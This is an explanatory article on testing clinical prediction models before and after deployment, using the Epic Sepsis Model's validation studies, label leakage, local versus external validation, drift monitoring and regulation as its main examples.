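A hospital that buys a pneumonia detector usually can't retrain it or examine the X-rays it was trained on, but it can test the program before relying on it. Hospitals often skip this step. By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses patients' electronic records instead of X-rays to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. That year, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital.

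### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells medical software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it about every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off the hospital chooses.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the Epic model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

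The label explains much of the difference between the two AUCs. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the useful one, but did not think its analysis was wrong.

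Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off and had not tuned the model to the hospital. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These were the patients in the study who had sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of them. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic also complained that the researchers had overlooked two published studies of the model. Results did vary, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83.

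### Scores that followed the doctors

The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score can rise when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them. The resulting alert flags something the doctor already suspected. The order works as a shortcut, much as a chest drain does for a collapsed-lung detector.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They took each patient's highest score before a cutoff in the stay and varied the cutoff.

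| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Using only scores from before the blood culture order lowered the AUC the most, from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing the same for fluids lowered it only to 0.61.

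Kamran and colleagues call this problem *label leakage*, but it doesn't account for the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier scores would be less accurate anyway because they are based on less information. The researchers also built a simple model that didn't use clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Roughly 0.09 of the drop may therefore come from predicting earlier, and the other 0.06 from the model's reliance on what clinicians did.

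Using the highest score may also partly explain an AUC below 0.5. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis typically stayed more than three days and had many more chances to get a high score. Still, there is little sign that the model could identify sepsis before the doctors did.

In *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic cited other hospitals' studies of the same version, which found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. These results could be compatible with the Michigan ones, because an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still make a busy team act faster. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics, so any benefit probably depends on what staff do with the alerts.

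### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt model that trains on each hospital's own records and uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic had begun work on it before the first Michigan study appeared. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the new model's inputs still include medication and procedures. The model could therefore still have learned to rely on what doctors had already done.

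In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using the scores it produced in daily use.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, scores until the patient met the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC, scores until clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
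| Cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores recorded after clinicians became suspicious, so the model evidently relied on much more than signs of their suspicion. Epic had changed the model type, label and training data together, so the study can't isolate which change helped.

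The label still depends partly on doctors, because Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would be labeled as not having sepsis. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which could add a sepsis label and make the model look more accurate than it is. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring.

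The cut-offs in the table show why a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three. Even with a suitable cut-off, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The researchers also had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. Those patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model's early scores are unreliable without one.

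The Sepsis-3 definition may also identify sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the definition. At Emory, the model's median warning came only 1.9 hours before patients met the definition.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

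### Which test catches which failure

Several kinds of test revealed the sepsis model's problems, and a hospital considering a pneumonia detector would need a similar range. Testing usually starts with the cheapest and safest tests and moves on to those that affect patients.

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| External test at other hospitals | Shortcuts peculiar to the training hospitals, such as side markers | Shortcuts that work everywhere, such as chest drains |
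| Local test on the hospital's own recent films | Poor calibration or an unsuitable cut-off for its patients | Shortcuts that also work locally |
| Subgroup test | Failures hidden by a good average | Groups that nobody thought to record |
| Silent running beside normal care | Broken data feeds, late scores and too many alerts | How doctors respond to the scores |
| Trial measuring patient outcomes | Harm, or a lack of benefit, in real use | Rare harms and later changes |
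| Monitoring after deployment | Decline after a new scanner or a change in routine | Errors in patients whose diagnosis nobody checks |

An external test is the natural first step, because the developer or independent researchers may already have done one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a review in which 70 of 86 deep-learning algorithms did worse on external data, about a quarter of them substantially. A buyer can't assume a product has had such a test. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou et al., 2026) reviewed 67 studies of general-purpose radiology image models and found that the studies were inconsistent in reporting tests across hospitals and scanners.

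A model that did well in tests at one hospital may do worse at another. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) explains that patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's first sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A cancer centre would therefore learn more from a test at another cancer centre than from one at a small general hospital.

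### Should local tests replace external ones?

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should stop treating an external test as proof that a model works. Researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also depend on how a hospital organises care, so there is no reason to expect them to work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

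One proposal is *recurring local validation*, in which each hospital would test the model on its own past data, run it without showing clinicians the results, adjust it if necessary, and repeat the tests for as long as the model is in use. Software companies already manage their own models this way. Epic moved in this direction when it decided to tune its sepsis model to each hospital.

A small local test would have caught some of the failures in earlier cases. The Mount Sinai network gave NIH films pneumonia probabilities that were far too high, which a test at the NIH would have revealed at once. A local test would also show whether a cut-off produces more alerts than the staff can handle.

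But a local test can miss a shortcut that works at that hospital. A detector that had learned to recognise Mount Sinai's wards would have passed an ordinary test there, because the ward did help to predict the label. Tuning the detector on local films could strengthen such a shortcut, while a test at another hospital might expose it. *From bedside to bench* makes the related argument that external tests show which links between predictors and outcomes are stable enough to rely on elsewhere.

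A hospital's own labels also reflect local reporting habits. *GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists in China reread CT scans from another collection that were labelled as showing a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest). They considered only 33.9% of them to show a hernia worth reporting under local practice. Retraining the paper's model on scans from a Chinese hospital raised its AUC there from 0.705 to 0.821. Some of that gain may come from learning how local radiologists write reports, which helps the model match those reports but doesn't necessarily make it better at finding disease.

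Small hospitals also have trouble collecting enough pneumonia cases for a precise test. If 1% of a hospital's films show pneumonia, a test on 2,000 films includes only about 20 cases. A detector that catches 16 of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Splitting those 20 cases by scanner or department would leave too few in each group for a useful estimate.

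*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests that a model one hospital builds for itself may need only local tests before silent running, while a model meant for many hospitals also needs external ones. This division is sensible, and commercial pneumonia detectors belong to the second group. Youssef and colleagues are right that an external test can't replace a local one, but the reverse is also true.

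### Estimating reliability from a few local labels

Labelling films takes a radiologist's time, so a hospital will want to know how few it needs to label. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, using three small open models, including MedGemma, and films from a Boston hospital, an American outpatient collection and a Spanish hospital. The models classified each of six findings, such as consolidation or a collapsed lung, as present or absent. Many such products give no measure of confidence, so the hospital has to work out how far to trust each kind of answer.

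In one case, a model's record at the other two sites suggested that it would agree with the new hospital's labels 97.0% of the time, but it agreed only 60.2% of the time. This was apparently MedGemma in Boston. Differences in prevalence probably explain much of the gap. At the other two sites, each finding was present in fewer than 10% of the films, so a model that nearly always answers "absent" will usually match the label. The findings were far more common in the Boston films with usable labels. When asked for a written statement on the Spanish films, MedGemma reported no finding as present in 21,862 judgments.

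The form of the question also changed the answers. Another model, LLaVA-Med, answered "absent" in all 60,070 judgments when asked for a statement on each finding, and "present" every time when asked yes-or-no questions. Hospitals therefore need to test a model with the exact wording they will use in practice.

The researchers then gave each new hospital between 25 and 200 labelled judgments and compared ways of estimating how often the model would be right. One simple method calculates, for each finding and each answer,

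estimated agreement = (y + α) ÷ (n + α + β)

where y of the n local judgments matched the label. The numbers α and β, which come mainly from the other hospitals, act like extra judgments that were right or wrong. Suppose α is 4 and β is 1. If 3 of 5 local judgments were right, the estimate is 7/10, or 70%. If 60 of 100 were right, it is 64/105, or 61%, because the local evidence now outweighs the rest.

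Yu and colleagues also tested a more elaborate procedure that chose among seven estimation methods based on how well each had worked at the other hospitals. They compared the approaches using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between an approach's estimate and the result, with a correct judgment counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Approach | Brier score |
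|---|---|
| One overall rate for every finding and answer | 0.1177 |
| Method chosen by its results at the other hospitals | 0.1083 |
| Statistical model using only local labels | 0.0855 |
| The simple formula above | 0.0853 |

The elaborate procedure did clearly worse than always using either simple method. Results from other hospitals were a poor guide even to which method would best estimate the model's reliability, perhaps because the procedure had results from only two.

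The simple formula's 95% uncertainty ranges were also too narrow. They contained the result 87.0% of the time overall, and only 78.2% of the time in Boston, where the model was hardest to judge. Most of the advantage of using local counts also came from Boston, so three hospitals are too few to confirm it. A researcher who reread some of the films agreed only moderately with the labels, so even an accurate estimate would not measure how often the model was medically right.

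A hospital with 200 labelled judgments can roughly estimate a model's reliability by simple counting. It can't safely skip the labelling and rely on figures from elsewhere. Newer and larger models may answer "absent" less often, but a hospital would have to test them to find out.

### Running the detector silently

After a detector passes tests on old films, a hospital can connect it to live systems and record its scores without showing them to doctors. This can catch faults such as the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's archive. It could also reveal missing images, for which a general model might still write a confident report.

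The silent run is a good time for subgroup tests, because staff can still record details that the archive lacks. For a pneumonia detector, the obvious groups are portable and fixed X-rays, each scanner, each department, and patients who had or hadn't started treatment. Splitting patients by treatment exposed the chest-drain shortcut. The hospital could also match X-rays with and without pneumonia on what it already knew, as the hip fracture researchers did, to see whether the score adds any information.

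The sepsis studies suggest also comparing the time of each score with the time when doctors acted. If a detector flags pneumonia only after the patient has started antibiotics, the hospital can count the flag as correct but not as useful.

Hospitals can run a model silently much more easily before deployment than after. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently in their 2026 study, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

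### Trials that measure what happens to patients

A detector can be accurate and still make no difference, because doctors may ignore it or already know what it reports. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gained nothing on average from an accurate AI. Doctors may also trust a detector too much. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough, because a confident but unexplained answer can distort the human's judgment.

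Only a test in which doctors use the detector's score can measure its effect on patients. Ideally, the hospital would choose at random which films the detector processes. It could then compare how soon patients with pneumonia received treatment, how many patients received antibiotics they didn't need, and how many became seriously ill or died. Deaths matter most but are fairly rare, so a trial large enough to detect a change in them may need several hospitals.

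Such studies are scarce. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a review of deep-learning systems that reportedly matched or beat clinicians. The review found that few of the studies were prospective and even fewer were randomised. But randomised trials are feasible in a busy hospital. Yasir Tarabichi, who co-wrote the 2026 sepsis study, had earlier helped run one in an emergency department, where a sepsis warning system alerted both doctors and pharmacists.

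Without randomisation, it is hard to know what caused an improvement. Epic cited a 44% reduction in the odds of death, which would be very large. It would lower a 10% death rate among sepsis patients to about 6%. If a hospital found such a reduction by comparing the years before and after it installed the model, better staffing or a new treatment policy could explain part of it. The 2026 study of the model's second version did not measure patient outcomes, so that version's higher AUCs don't show that it saves more lives.

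### Monitoring after deployment

A pneumonia detector that helps patients this year could become less accurate next year if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see a different mix of patients.

Hospitals need to monitor more than the AUC. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one hospital, the AUC and the rate of disease stayed about the same over the years, but the models raised more alerts and wrongly flagged more patients. This was probably because staff were recording more observations for each patient, which changed the models' inputs.

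The same thing could easily happen with X-rays. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 films show pneumonia, and a detector flags 24 of these along with 100 healthy films. About 19% of its alerts are right. If a new scanner makes every film look slightly more suspicious, the detector may still rank the films in the same order, but it might flag 200 healthy ones. If it catches the same 24 cases, only about 11% of its alerts are right. A hospital that counted alerts each week would notice this quickly and could then adjust the cut-off.

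But counting alerts doesn't show whether they are right. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* explains that tracking a model's inputs and outputs is easy but may miss a decline that matters to patients, while tracking its errors requires the true diagnosis, which may not be readily available. One reasonable compromise is for a radiologist to regularly check a random sample of films, including some that the detector did not flag, and a larger sample after any change of scanner, software or routine.

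A working model can also distort the data used to judge it. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. If staff retrain the model on those records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk, the same error as in the asthma case. Randomly withholding some alerts would solve this problem, but it could be unethical once the hospital has good evidence that the alerts help.

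### Does the model need to be readable?

Some researchers think hospitals could avoid many of these problems by refusing to use black boxes, models whose reasoning people can't follow. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, told NPR that she had "never seen a high-stakes decision" for which a readable model could not be equally accurate. She also opposes adding a second program to explain a black box because the explanation can give doctors a false sense of security, and the experiments on heat maps support her on that point.

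Nigam Shah of Stanford, who co-wrote the case for local validation, disagrees about what matters most. He points out that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. He thinks a hospital should ask whether an algorithm has been tested enough for its intended use, what action will follow from its output, who will take that action and what it will cost.

Shah's own example is an algorithm that searched the records of newly admitted patients for those likely to die soon, so that doctors could consider them for palliative care. It was not very accurate, but he thought this was acceptable because it only had to find some of the most severe cases. Stephanie Harman, a palliative care doctor at Stanford, found it more confusing than helpful, because the patients closest to death are not always the ones who most need her service. An interpretable model that predicted death would have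 had the same fault. This supports Shah's emphasis on the action that follows a prediction, but it also means that testing how well his algorithm predicted death would not have been enough.

Epic's sepsis model complicates the arguments both for and against requiring readable models. The first version was a form of logistic regression, the readable method that the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had preferred to neural networks, and Epic said its customers could see the full formula. Hundreds of hospitals still installed it, and it worked poorly at several of them. The second version combines many decision trees and is harder to read, but it did better at all four health systems that tested it. But anyone who read the first version's formula could have asked why a model meant to prompt treatment was using antibiotics as an input, though it took testing to show how much this fault mattered.

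Rudin's claim is well supported for tables of patient facts, where Caruana's additive model matched less readable methods. It is harder to apply to X-rays, where the inputs are pixels. If a readable detector proves equally accurate, a hospital should prefer it, though it would still need the same tests. It would be easier to repair, and doctors could see which context its score already includes and avoid counting that context twice.

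How much testing a detector needs depends partly on what the hospital does with its scores, as Shah suggests. If the detector only moves suspicious films up a radiologist's list, and the radiologist still reads every film promptly, a false alarm wastes a little time. If the hospital uses a low score to send patients home without a radiologist's reading, one missed pneumonia could be fatal, so this use requires much stronger evidence, even if the program is the same.

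### What regulators ask for

A hospital can't assume that a regulator has already done this testing. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, most AI imaging products reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. This route doesn't require a prospective clinical study, so a cleared detector may never have been tested in a trial of whether it helps patients, or on films from the hospital about to buy it.

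Regulators ask for even less detail about what happens after a sale. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration and European authorities stress continued monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance. Companies and hospitals have to choose a method themselves, and many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor performance routinely.

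Professional bodies could write a common standard, but *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that getting hospitals to adopt a voluntary one would be hard without pressure from regulators. Singh drew a similar conclusion from the first sepsis study, calling for more oversight of clinical software and for models that outsiders can easily test and hospitals can easily switch off.
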